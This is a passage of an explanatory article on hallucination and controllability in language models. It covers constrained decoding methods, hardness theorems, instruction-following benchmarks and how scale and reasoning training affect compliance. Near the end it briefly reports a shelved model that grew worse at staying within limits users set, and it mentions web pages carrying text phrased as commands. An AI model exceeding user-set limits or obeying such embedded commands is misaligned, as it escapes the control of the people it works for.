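LeCun's preferred replacement is an energy-based model, not a diffusion model. It takes a question x and a possible answer y and computes a number, the energy E(x, y), which is low if the two fit together and high if they do not. The system answers by searching for the y with the lowest energy. In the version LeCun sketched on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the search can revise any part of the answer, including early choices, before a decoder puts it into words.

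Whether this would reduce hallucination depends on what the energy measures. Energies can be converted into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If developers trained the model so that these probabilities matched human text, the model would still be imitating text, and Kalai and colleagues' bound would apply to it. For a stranger's birthday, all 365 dates would have about the same energy, and no search could identify the right one. To keep the model from inventing a date, developers would have to train it to give "I don't know" a lower energy than any of the dates, just as they have to train an autoregressive model to abstain.

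LeCun also wants systems to plan their actions with a world model. This suits tasks in which a system can observe the results of its actions, such as moving a cup. But when a system answers a question about a birthday, nothing it says will change the date or reveal it. Planning could still help if the system could look the date up and predicted that answering from memory would probably fail. Assistants built on autoregressive models can already search the web, though, so a fair comparison would have to give both kinds of system the same sources.

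Neither Guo and Tan nor Atabuzzaman and Thomas included an energy-based model or a world-model planner in their comparisons. Their results count against the claim that writing from left to right is the main cause of hallucination, but they are not evidence for or against the systems LeCun wants to build instead.

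## Does writing left to right make a model hard to control?

If a user asks for a sentence that ends with "in the park", a model that writes one token at a time has to choose the first word before it writes the ending, and some first words lead to that ending much more easily than others. The same problem arises with any requirement on the whole text, such as a rhyme, an exact length or a program that has to run. This problem is a better argument for LeCun's claim that autoregressive models are "not controllable" than his formula for accumulating errors.

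### The right probability for the next token

To meet a requirement without otherwise changing how it writes, a model should choose each token with this probability:

P(next token | text so far, requirement) = P(next token | text so far) × P(finished text meets the requirement | text so far, next token) / Z

The model already computes the first factor. The second is the combined probability of every continuation that meets the requirement, so it depends on tokens not yet written. Z is the sum of the product of these factors over all possible next tokens, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations, far too many to go through one by one.

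In a small example, the first token is either A or B:

| First token | Model's own probability | Chance of meeting the requirement afterwards | Product | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9.0% | 91% |

Developers usually enforce hard constraints by masking (excluding) forbidden tokens during sampling. Here the mask allows both A and B, since either can still lead to a valid text, so the model picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask restricts the second token to the 1% of continuations that are valid. Every output meets the requirement, but 90% start with A, compared with only 9% of the valid texts the model would write without the mask.

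A simple way to get the right distribution is to let the model write freely and have a program discard every text that fails the requirement. In the example, 9.9% of texts pass, so a valid one takes about ten attempts. The model still writes from left to right, so the order of writing does not make control impossible. The difficulty is the number of attempts, which would be about a million for a requirement that one text in a million meets.

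Masking causes no distortion when every allowed token leaves the same chance of meeting the constraint, because the look-ahead factor then cancels out. Banning a rare symbol comes close to this case. The distortion is large when an early token greatly affects whether the text can still meet the constraint.

### When a valid output ignores the request

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the distortion in a real model. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid strings, which allowed every five-digit string that starts with 1 but only 00000 among those that start with 0. Masking made the model worse at following the instruction, and its strings ended in 1 only 30% of the time. It generated 0 as the first digit about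 half the time, and the mask then allowed only 00000.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work through the same grammar for a model that picks each digit at random. There are 17 valid strings, so each should appear about 6% of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

A mask that checks only whether the next token immediately breaks a rule can also lead to a dead end. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the text may reach a point where every possible token breaks a rule, and the program then has to go back and try again.

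Larger models may need masks less. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a constraint that matches the intended programs well helps Gemma-2-2B more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B. One possible reason is that the larger model already writes valid code most of the time.

### Training a predictor of the future

One remedy is to train a second network to estimate the look-ahead factor. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier on unfinished texts, each labeled by whether the complete text had the desired property. In the example above, about 900 of 1,000 free texts would start with A, and about 9 of those would succeed. About 100 would start with B, and 90 of those would succeed. A classifier trained on these texts could learn the success rates, 1% for A and 90% for B. At each step, FUDGE multiplies the language model's probabilities by the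 classifier's estimates. To save time, it does this only for the language model's 200 most probable tokens.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, GPT2-Medium had to write a ten-syllable second line that followed the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2. With FUDGE, the lines met all the requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and 0% for the original model. The automatic check is so narrow that Shakespeare's own lines passed it only 45% of the time.

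In one completion, the line had to be ten syllables long and rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables the model could have written "clear", but the rhyme would have come two syllables too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. The model still wrote from left to right, but the predictor had accounted for how the line had to end.

The lines were less fluent, with an automatic grammar score of 0.44, down from 0.52 for the original GPT-2. FUDGE also can't guarantee success, because its classifier only estimates the chance of success and the best token may not be among the 200 it considers.

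### A simpler model that can add up every future

Another remedy replaces the look-ahead factor with one from a much simpler model, where it can be calculated exactly. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) present a version called GeLaTo, which trains a hidden Markov model on text written by the language model. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving between a fixed number of states, each with its own probabilities for the token it produces and for the next state. Given the current state, the earlier text has no further effect on what comes next.

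This makes it possible to calculate the chance of success by working backwards from the end. Suppose state 1 leads to itself 70% of the time and to state 2 the other 30%. With one token fewer left to write, the chance of success is 10% from state 1 and 50% from state 2. If we ignore the token produced in this step, the chance of success from state 1 is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. Repeating this for each state and position covers all continuations without listing them. The shortcut does not work on the language model itself, because its probabilities depend on the entire earlier text, as *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) explains.

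GeLaTo could only require that certain keywords appear. Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extends it to any requirement that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads a text one token at a time and tracks its progress with a limited number of states. To check for the phrase "gets cold", it needs three states: nothing relevant yet, "gets" just read, and phrase found. For a text of n tokens, an automaton with m connections between states and a hidden Markov model with h states, the number of operations grows as n × m × h². With 32 tokens, 100 connections and 1,000 hidden states, that is about 3 billion operations, while checking every possible text would mean going through roughly 10¹⁵⁰ of them.

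Both systems guarantee that the text meets the requirement, because the look-ahead factor is exactly zero for any token that would make the requirement impossible to meet. Neither needs new training when the requirement changes, whereas FUDGE needs a predictor for each kind of requirement.

CommonGen tests methods like these on writing a natural sentence that contains three to five given words, in any form. All the methods in the table used GPT2-large. BLEU-4 measures how much the generated sentences overlap with ones people wrote.

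| Method | Requirement met | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| A*esque (heuristic search) | 98.8% | 28.2 |
| GeLaTo | 100% | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 31.5 |
| LTLA | 100% | 32.1 |

LTLA is a newer companion model from *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025). GPT-2 was also trained with the keywords for FUDGE and A*esque, but not for GeLaTo, Ctrl-G and LTLA. These three all meet the requirement every time but differ in BLEU-4, probably because some estimate the look-ahead factor more accurately than others.

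The "in the park" example shows the difference from masking. With guidance, a masking tool, the model wrote a disjointed fragment about a silhouette and then attached the phrase, while with Ctrl-G it wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Zhang and colleagues chose this example themselves, but they also ran a human evaluation in which models had to insert text into stories while including given phrases and keeping to a given length. Ctrl-G with TULU2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced fluent text that met the requirements over 30% more often than GPT-4. GPT-4's text got worse as the requirements became more complex, while Ctrl-G's stayed good. At least for that generation of models, improving how tokens were chosen helped more than using a stronger model.

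A finite automaton can check for a phrase or a length, but not for politeness. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) adapts the hidden Markov model to estimate qualities such as style and safety. None of these methods ensures that a statement is true, and an automaton that requires a date in the answer could cause a hallucination by ruling out "I don't know".

### Several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids a separate predictor by generating many drafts in parallel. After each token, a program weights each draft by how well it fits the requirement so far, copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low weights.

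In the A and B example, about 90 of 100 drafts start with A and 10 with B. At the second token, each A draft gets a weight of 0.01 and each B draft a weight of 0.9. The total weights are 0.9 for A and 9 for B, so after copying and dropping, about 91 of the 100 drafts start with B, which is the correct share. But with only five drafts, there is a 59% chance that none starts with B, and then copying can't produce any that do.

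In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) used the method to make Meta's LLaMA models fill gaps in a text, follow syntax rules and write text that suits two prompts at once. They estimate that it takes about as much computation as beam search, a common procedure that also keeps several drafts. Zhang and colleagues object in their Ctrl-G paper that nobody can guarantee how many drafts are enough and that results often vary a lot from run to run.

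### Correcting the mask

Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and learns from each text it generates. When every digit is equally likely, ordinary masking starts the string with 0 half the time. After generating 00000, ASAp finds that only one of the 16 strings that start with 0 is valid. It lowers the look-ahead factor for 0 from 1 to 1/16, which reduces the probability of starting with 0 from 1/2 to the correct 1/17. Real grammars have far more branches, so learning takes much longer. Park and colleagues proved that ASAp eventually reaches the right distribution, but on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

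Reaching the right distribution also didn't reliably produce better answers. With Mistral-7B, ASAp gave correct programs 38% more often than masking on bit-manipulation problems, but 73% less often on text-manipulation problems. On one bit problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 programs were correct, against 12 with masking. On another problem, it produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. The formula preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which helps only if the model gives correct ones higher probability.

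Özgü and colleagues get a similar correction in far less time with SHIM. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 texts without constraints, record which ones are valid, and train a small predictor on them. This predictor works like FUDGE's, but it also uses information that the masking software already keeps about the text's current position in the grammar. The mask stays in place, so every output is still valid. Averaged over the grammars, SHIM's distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's was, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

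*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the correction into the language model. The model generates text with the mask applied during reinforcement learning, and the reward depends on the whole output, so training can teach it to avoid first tokens that lead to bad outputs.

### Some look-ahead is too expensive for any fast model

Every remedy above estimates the look-ahead factor or restricts the requirement. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that this is sometimes unavoidable. They used logical formulas such as

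(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

Anyone can quickly check that the formula is true when A₁, A₂ and A₄ are true and A₃ is false. But a model that has read a formula must work out whether a solution exists before it can give the right probability that one follows. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false values, and no known method is fast for all such formulas.

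Lin and colleagues showed that for some sets of texts, a program can easily check whether a text belongs, but the correct next-token probabilities are too hard to compute or even approximate. More training data or computation doesn't help, and a larger network helps only if the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, so that the model can in effect store the answers. The proof relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about how hard such problems are.

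*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) contains a closely related theorem about control. Even if a language model is fast and a program can quickly check the requirement, there may be no fast autoregressive model that can write all the valid texts and no others. The theorem assumes P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

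These theorems concern the worst case, such as a hard logic puzzle with 100 variables. Producing a valid data format or a rhyme is much easier, so the theorems don't explain why a model might use a comma after a user has forbidden it.

They don't clearly favour LeCun's alternative either. An energy-based model can score a finished answer quickly and so represent the rule exactly, but Lin and colleagues note that it gives up efficient sampling. On a hard logic puzzle, finding an answer can take just as long.

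Lin and colleagues' other alternative is an autoregressive model with latent variables, which here are extra text the model generates before the answer. Assistants that write out their reasoning do this. A model could write down a possible solution, check it, and try another before answering. *PENCIL* (2025) includes a proof that a token-by-token generator can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token per step. Writing from left to right therefore doesn't limit what a model can compute if it can write enough before answering. But a puzzle that takes 10³⁰ steps still takes 10³⁰ tokens, and the proof doesn't show that training will produce such a generator.

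### Planning a rhyme inside the network

Training can also teach a model to look ahead without writing anything down. People who write couplets often choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it, so the line's early words contain clues about the last one. A model trained to predict such text can lower its cross-entropy by anticipating the rhyme.

In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found evidence that the model plans ahead while writing left to right. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up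 to "green".

The interventions are stronger evidence than the activity alone because they changed both the last word and the words before it. The model had apparently learned a rough version of the look-ahead factor for rhymes, which Yang and Klein had to add to GPT-2 from outside. But this learned version offers no guarantee, and a rhyme at the end of a short line is much easier to anticipate than the end of a long program.

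### Diffusion models on formats and fixed words

Diffusion models have an advantage if the developer knows where the required words should go. The developer can put "in the park" in the last positions and have the model fill in the text before it. The ending is part of the model's input at every step, so even its choice of the first word can take the ending into account. Training on randomly masked text teaches the model to fill gaps like these. The advantage is smaller if the phrase may appear anywhere, or if the requirement is that a program runs, because the developer then can't set specific words in specific positions.

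Autoregressive models can also fill gaps. Developers of coding assistants train models for this by showing them the text on both sides before they write the middle. Ctrl-G can also do it, since an automaton can require the text after the gap.

Diffusion-LM, a 2022 system, used gradients to meet more general requirements, according to the survey *Diffusion Language Models for Mobile Edge Agentic AI* (2026). A classifier scores the unfinished draft, and the system adjusts the whole draft in the direction that raises the score. The language model does not need retraining for each task. The classifier is similar to FUDGE's, but it can affect every position at once.

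Later diffusion models haven't clearly outperformed autoregressive ones. *Flexible-length Text Infilling for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a model that fills in text around required words. The model outperformed other diffusion models on most measures but only approached the performance of autoregressive models. The earlier diffusion models did well with up to six required tokens, but their output quickly became invalid when more were required.

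In *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) had LLaDA turn Wikipedia biographies into records with fixed fields in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. With an ordinary prompt, the model often got the structure wrong. They report scores for valid structure below 65% in one sentence and as high as about 87%, with 32 steps, in the next. Either would be too low for software that depends on the format. They then put the brackets and field names in place before generation and left gaps for the values, which made the structure nearly perfect after eight steps.

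Most of that improvement comes from the template rather than from diffusion. The developer has already written the field names, so the model has little chance to get them wrong. A program could do the same for an autoregressive model by writing the brackets and field names and having the model generate only the values. Xiong and colleagues' main results compare different ways of using LLaDA, so they don't show that LLaDA is easier to control than an autoregressive model of the same size.

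*Dynamic Infilling Anchors for Format-Constrained Generation in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) makes the broader claim that diffusion models have a fundamental advantage with strict templates, because they can plan a text's length separately from its content. Its method adjusts the gaps while the model writes, which adds some computation. Someone still has to specify the fixed parts by hand, so the method suits forms better than conversations.

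A fairer test would train both kinds of model on the same text and then give them the same requirements. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains both with identical data, hardware and computation. But its models have only 123 to 163 million parameters, and it compares how they train and how well they write, not whether they meet requirements.

Xiong and colleagues also found that better control can increase hallucination. With 32 steps, the share of fields containing information that the biography didn't support was 40.9% for the ordinary prompt and 46.3% for the template, because the model tended to fill every gap. When they told the model to write "null" where it had nothing to enter, the share fell to 33.1%.

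## Do larger models follow instructions more reliably?

Most requests come without a mask or template to enforce them, so the model has to comply on its own. Larger models usually comply better than smaller ones from the same family, but the gain varies a lot, and a change in post-training can matter as much as a large difference in size.

### Instructions a program can check

IFEval, the test mentioned at the start, has 541 prompts with up to three instructions each. The instructions are of 25 kinds that a program can check, such as a minimum length or an exact closing phrase. *LiveBench* (2024) keeps the 16 kinds its developers considered realistic and applies them to tasks such as summarising a newspaper article. It scores only whether the model followed the instructions, so a poor summary can get full marks.

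Short lists of instructions, like those in IFEval, no longer separate good models well. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B all score between 84% and 86% on IFEval. When given ten instructions in one prompt, GPT-4o followed all ten 21% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 19% and Qwen2.5-72B 2%.

Checking responses with a program rather than a language model also matters. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to prompts with ten instructions, it passed 66% of the responses, but only 21% met every instruction.

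### The odds of meeting ten instructions

Suppose a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time. If its failures are independent, it follows all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), which is LeCun's formula with instructions in place of tokens. The figure would be 95% if the failures always occurred together and 50% if no two ever did.

Harada and colleagues tested the formula on 216 writing tasks, varying the number of compatible instructions attached to each task from one to ten. The two "expected" columns in the table show the model's average success rate raised to the tenth power.

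| Model | Success on one instruction alone | Success on each of ten | All ten, expected from the rate alone | All ten, expected from the rate among ten | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
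| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 91% | 74% | 39% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 80% | 55% | 11% | 0.3% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows a single instruction 95% of the time. Given ten at once, it follows each one 93% of the time, so it follows all ten only 48% of the time. Across six models, estimating the rate of following all ten by multiplying the success rates for instructions given alone was off by 34 percentage points on average. Multiplying the success rates for the same instructions in a list of ten was off by only 2 points. Failures are therefore close to independent, but each instruction is harder to follow when there are others.

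Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension between instructions grows with their number and explains an important part of the decline in instruction following as more are added. Even instructions that seem compatible can conflict. In Harada and colleagues' programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Some of the failures may have come from one of those other rules, which asked for the MIT License notice. The longest line in the notice's usual layout has 78 characters, so adding a comment mark and a space takes it over the limit.

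Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a harder test on newer models, with 36 kinds of constraint and up to 12 in a prompt. Averaged over 15 models, success on each of k constraints followed

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

which gives 41% at eight constraints. The models met all eight together 5.7% of the time. That is far more than 0.41⁸, which is 0.08%, and it might seem to show that failures come together. But averaging over unequal models produces the same gap. If two of the 15 met each constraint 90% of the time and the other 13 a third of the time, the average would be 41% and the joint rate nearly 6%, even with independent failures. When Vasileva compared pairs of constraints within each model, the average correlation was only 0.07. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as two that both require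 the right number of sentences.

The result was different for images. An earlier version of Vasileva's study also had models select objects in generated scenes. Failures on that task had a correlation of 0.89, since a model that misreads the scene gets nearly everything wrong.

Failures also repeat when a model tries again. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. The gain peaked at 22–24 percentage points, compared with the 51–54 points expected if the attempts were independent. Planning first didn't help, and checking and revising answers added 0 to 11.5 points.

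### From 10 keywords to 5,000

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* The benchmark asks a model to write a business report that must include 10 to 500 specified words. They tested 20 models and scored each by the share of those words that appeared exactly as given. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 500 words, with 69%.

Accuracy fell in three patterns as the number of required words grew. The best reasoning models stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. Others, such as GPT-4.1, lost accuracy steadily, and weaker ones fell steeply at first and levelled off at 7–15%. A high score can still mean that almost every report breaks an instruction. GPT-4.1 included 95.4% of the words when 100 were required, but if it missed each word independently, it would include all 100 in less than 1% of reports.

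Most models' reports stayed about as coherent as the list of required keywords grew, but o3's and o4-mini's became markedly less coherent. Jaroslawicz and colleagues think this is partly because these two models avoid long outputs. With 500 keywords, o3's reports ran to about 1,500 tokens, or roughly one keyword for every three tokens.

In May 2026 Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, repeated the test. Its article *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that three of the original models gave similar results to the year before, while newer ones included all 500 words. Arize therefore built a list of 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half when asked to include 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half when asked for 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% at up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. The test was informal and had few runs,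 but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

The success rate of GPT-5.5, the best model in Vasileva's study, fell below 50% at seven constraints, although a model that meets each instruction 99% of the time should meet seven together 93% of the time. The kind of instruction evidently matters more than the number. An instruction to include a keyword is met once the word appears, and a longer report has room for more keywords, but a limit on the number of sentences can be broken at any point until the end. Vasileva found that with each added constraint, the success rate for constraints on structure fell by twice as large a share of its initial value as the rate for constraints on words.

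### Size within a family

Models from different families differ in training as well as size, so comparisons within a family better isolate the effect of size. On IFScale, larger models clearly outperform smaller ones from the same family. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its GPT-4.1 models, but it sells mini and nano as the smaller versions.

| Model | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
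|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93.2% | 80.0% | 44.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 72.8% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 16.2% |

Harada and colleagues also found that a larger Gemma 2 model followed instructions more reliably than a smaller one. When given five instructions, the 9-billion-parameter version followed all of them 37% of the time, compared with 8% for the 2-billion version.

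The advantage of larger models doesn't continue at every size. In Vasileva's study, Llama 3.1 met every constraint in 12.4% of prompts with 405 billion parameters and in 11.6% with 70 billion.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer series. Its test, MathIF, adds one to three instructions, such as "no commas", to each of 420 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of responses that followed every instruction, whether or not the solution was right. The second family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1.

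| Parameters | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 27.9% | – |
| 1.5–1.7 billion | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 4 billion | 44.1% | – |
| 7–8 billion | 37.9% | 26.4% |
| 14 billion | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| 32 billion | 43.8% | 42.6% |

The fine-tuned models improve with every increase in size, but only slightly after 14 billion parameters. Qwen3's score drops twice. With 420 problems, chance can move each score by up to about 5 points either way, so these drops may not be real. Still, Qwen3 also shows no clear gain after 14 billion.

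Researchers once worried that performance on some tasks would decline steadily as models grew. The Inverse Scaling Prize, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models did worse. One winning task asked for a famous saying with an unexpected last word, and larger models were more likely to write the usual ending. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on some of the prize tasks rose again in still larger models, though often only to about the level of the smallest. On four tasks, performance kept falling under the default test conditions. A well-known reversal occurred on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible when luck decided the outcome. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows accuracy falling across the company's smaller models, but GPT-4 answered almost every case correctly.

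### Long conversations and conflicting instructions

As a conversation goes on, instructions accumulate and the early ones get farther from the text the model is writing. Harada and colleagues also added their instructions one turn at a time, and success again fell as the number grew. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of instructions.

Some instructions in a conversation also take priority over others. With a customer-service assistant, for example, the company writes standing instructions, customers make requests, and a web page the assistant opens may contain text phrased as a command. Developers generally want the assistant to put the company's instructions above the customer's, and both above the web page's. Even a very capable model would fail at this if it followed every instruction it saw. Benchmarks such as IHEval test whether models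 respect this ranking separately from how well they follow instructions in general.

Models also show consistent preferences when instructions of equal rank conflict. Vasileva included 444 prompts that no text could satisfy. When one instruction banned the letter "e" and another required the word "telephone", models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one banned digits and another required numbers with a given sum, they followed the ban 91% of the time. All 15 models had the same preferences, so size doesn't seem to determine them. A fixed preference is a problem if the instruction the model breaks comes from someone with more authority.

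### What reasoning training does to obedience

Fu and colleagues examined whether teaching a model to reason makes it worse at following instructions. They trained each of four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in several ways without changing its size. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter general model followed every instruction in 16.0% of responses and averaged 13.6 on mathematics tests. Fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered the share of responses that followed every instruction to 7.9% and raised the mathematics score to 23.1. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the share to 10.5% and raised the score to 28.4.

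The other three models lost about 2 points at most, which could be chance, so the evidence for a large effect comes from one model. Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. They tested this by repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction in 59.3% of responses, up from 43.8%, but solved only 63.8% of the problems, down from 70.0%.

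In other results, models usually followed instructions more reliably when they reasoned more. In Harada and colleagues' test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 met all ten instructions twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters. OpenAI's o3-mini met all ten 53% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64% at medium and 78% at high. On IFScale with 500 required words, o3 improved from 52% to 63% when effort went from medium to high. Reasoning first raised Claude Opus 4's score from 45% to 52% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 43% to 40%.

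Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Harada and colleagues' writing tasks consist mostly of following instructions, and R1 goes through these one by one in its reasoning. On MathIF, the reasoning is mainly about the mathematics, and Fu and colleagues rewarded only the solution in training. Reasoning can help a model follow instructions if the model uses the extra computation to work through them.

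Models follow instructions about their reasoning less reliably than instructions about their answers. *ReasonIF* (2025), a test from Together AI and Stanford University, measures whether models follow instructions to reason in a particular language or format, among others. The open models it covers, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, each complied in less than a quarter of cases.

### Too little capability or the wrong reward?

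One possible explanation for these failures is that models lack the capability to comply and will gain it with scale. This fits instructions that require counting or keeping track. In Vasileva's study, a response with 48 words instead of 50 fails, even though the model plainly interpreted the request correctly. Larger GPT-4.1 and Gemma 2 models did better, and so did the same o3-mini network with more computation.

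The other reading is that models could often comply, but post-training rewards something else. Qwen3-32B improved when Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction, which is hard to explain if the model couldn't follow it. When they added a small reward bonus of 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model followed every instruction in 14.5% of responses instead of 10.5%, though its mathematics score fell from 28.4 to 24.8. The bonus did not help the two models that Qwen's developers had specialised for mathematics.

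The best-known comparison is from 2022, when OpenAI used human ratings to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training thus outweighed a more than hundredfold difference in size, although the raters judged overall helpfulness rather than strict compliance with instructions.

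Scale and longer reasoning are more likely to help with some instructions, such as an exact word count or a list of 500 keywords. They can't settle whose instruction takes priority or when a model should stop and ask, because developers have to decide these things and then reward the chosen behavior in training. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in those tests the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, which suggests that capability alone had not secured compliance.

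## Which predictions would tell the explanations apart?

A new assistant that hallucinates less than its predecessor fits all four explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time and look for a result that only some of the explanations predict. The table lists the results that follow from each explanation for six such changes. "Errors" means wrong answers as a share of all questions, except in the row on answer length, where it means false claims as a share of all claims.

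| Change | If token-by-token writing is the cause | If imitating text is the cause | If too little scale is the cause | If grading is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the order of writing, with data, size and objective fixed | Errors fall if the model can also revise | No change at equal fit | No change | No change |
| Lengthen the answer, with equally hard claims | Errors rise towards the end | No rise | No rise, or one that shrinks with size | No rise |
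| Add parameters, with data fixed | Errors fall but still rise with length | Errors fall until only missing facts remain | Errors keep falling | Errors fall, but the model still guesses when it lacks the answer |
| Repeat rare facts in the training data | Errors fall on those facts | Errors fall on those facts, not on missing ones | Errors fall on those facts | Errors fall on those facts |
| State a penalty for errors | Little change | Little change in a base model | Large models adjust better | Errors fall at every size, if training rewarded abstention |
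| Put a constraint later in the text | Compliance falls in left-to-right models only | No prediction | Compliance falls less in large models | Distance has no effect |

### Order and length

If imitation is the cause, changing the order should make no difference between models that fit the data equally well, because the singleton bound does not depend on order. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound that applies to any algorithm.

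LeCun's formula predicts that generating text in a new order will make a difference only if that order also lets the model correct its mistakes, so a fair test of his claim has to include a model that can edit its own text.

To compare the predictions about length, suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 10% chance of introducing an error. An error might make every later claim false. The language model might instead have a 50% chance of recovering at each later claim, as in the recovery model, or the errors might not affect one another.

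| Assumption | 1st claim false | 5th claim false | 20th claim false | All 20 claims true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 10% | 41% | 88% | 12% |
| Recovery half the time | 10% | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| Independent errors | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

LeCun's formula gives only the last column, which is the same in every row, so a steep drop in the share of flawless long answers is not evidence that one error leads to another. To test for that, an experimenter has to compare early and late claims of equal difficulty.

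### Parameters, repetition, penalties and constraints

More parameters can help only with facts that are in the training data. Suppose a fifth of the questions concern people the data never mentions, and the model has stored the answers to half of the rest. If it always answers, it gets 60% of all questions wrong, ignoring lucky guesses. Enough extra parameters could bring this down to 20%, but no further. A supporter of scale who expects errors to fall below 20% has to predict that larger models will abstain on questions about people missing from the data.

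Repeating rare facts in the training data is the weakest test of the explanations, since all of them allow a model to learn a fact better from more examples. It can still help distinguish a shortage of parameters from a shortage of examples. If a network of fixed size learns the repeated facts without losing others, it already had enough parameters for them. Miao and Kearns repeated randomly chosen training examples, and suspect that repeating the facts seen only once would reduce hallucination more.

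The wording of the repetitions matters too. In one part of *Physics of Language Models*, models trained on five reworded and reordered biographies of each person correctly answered over 96.6% of questions about people left out of the question-answering training. Models trained on a single version of each biography answered 9.7%. An experiment that only repeats rare facts word for word could therefore find little benefit even if repeating them in different words would have worked.

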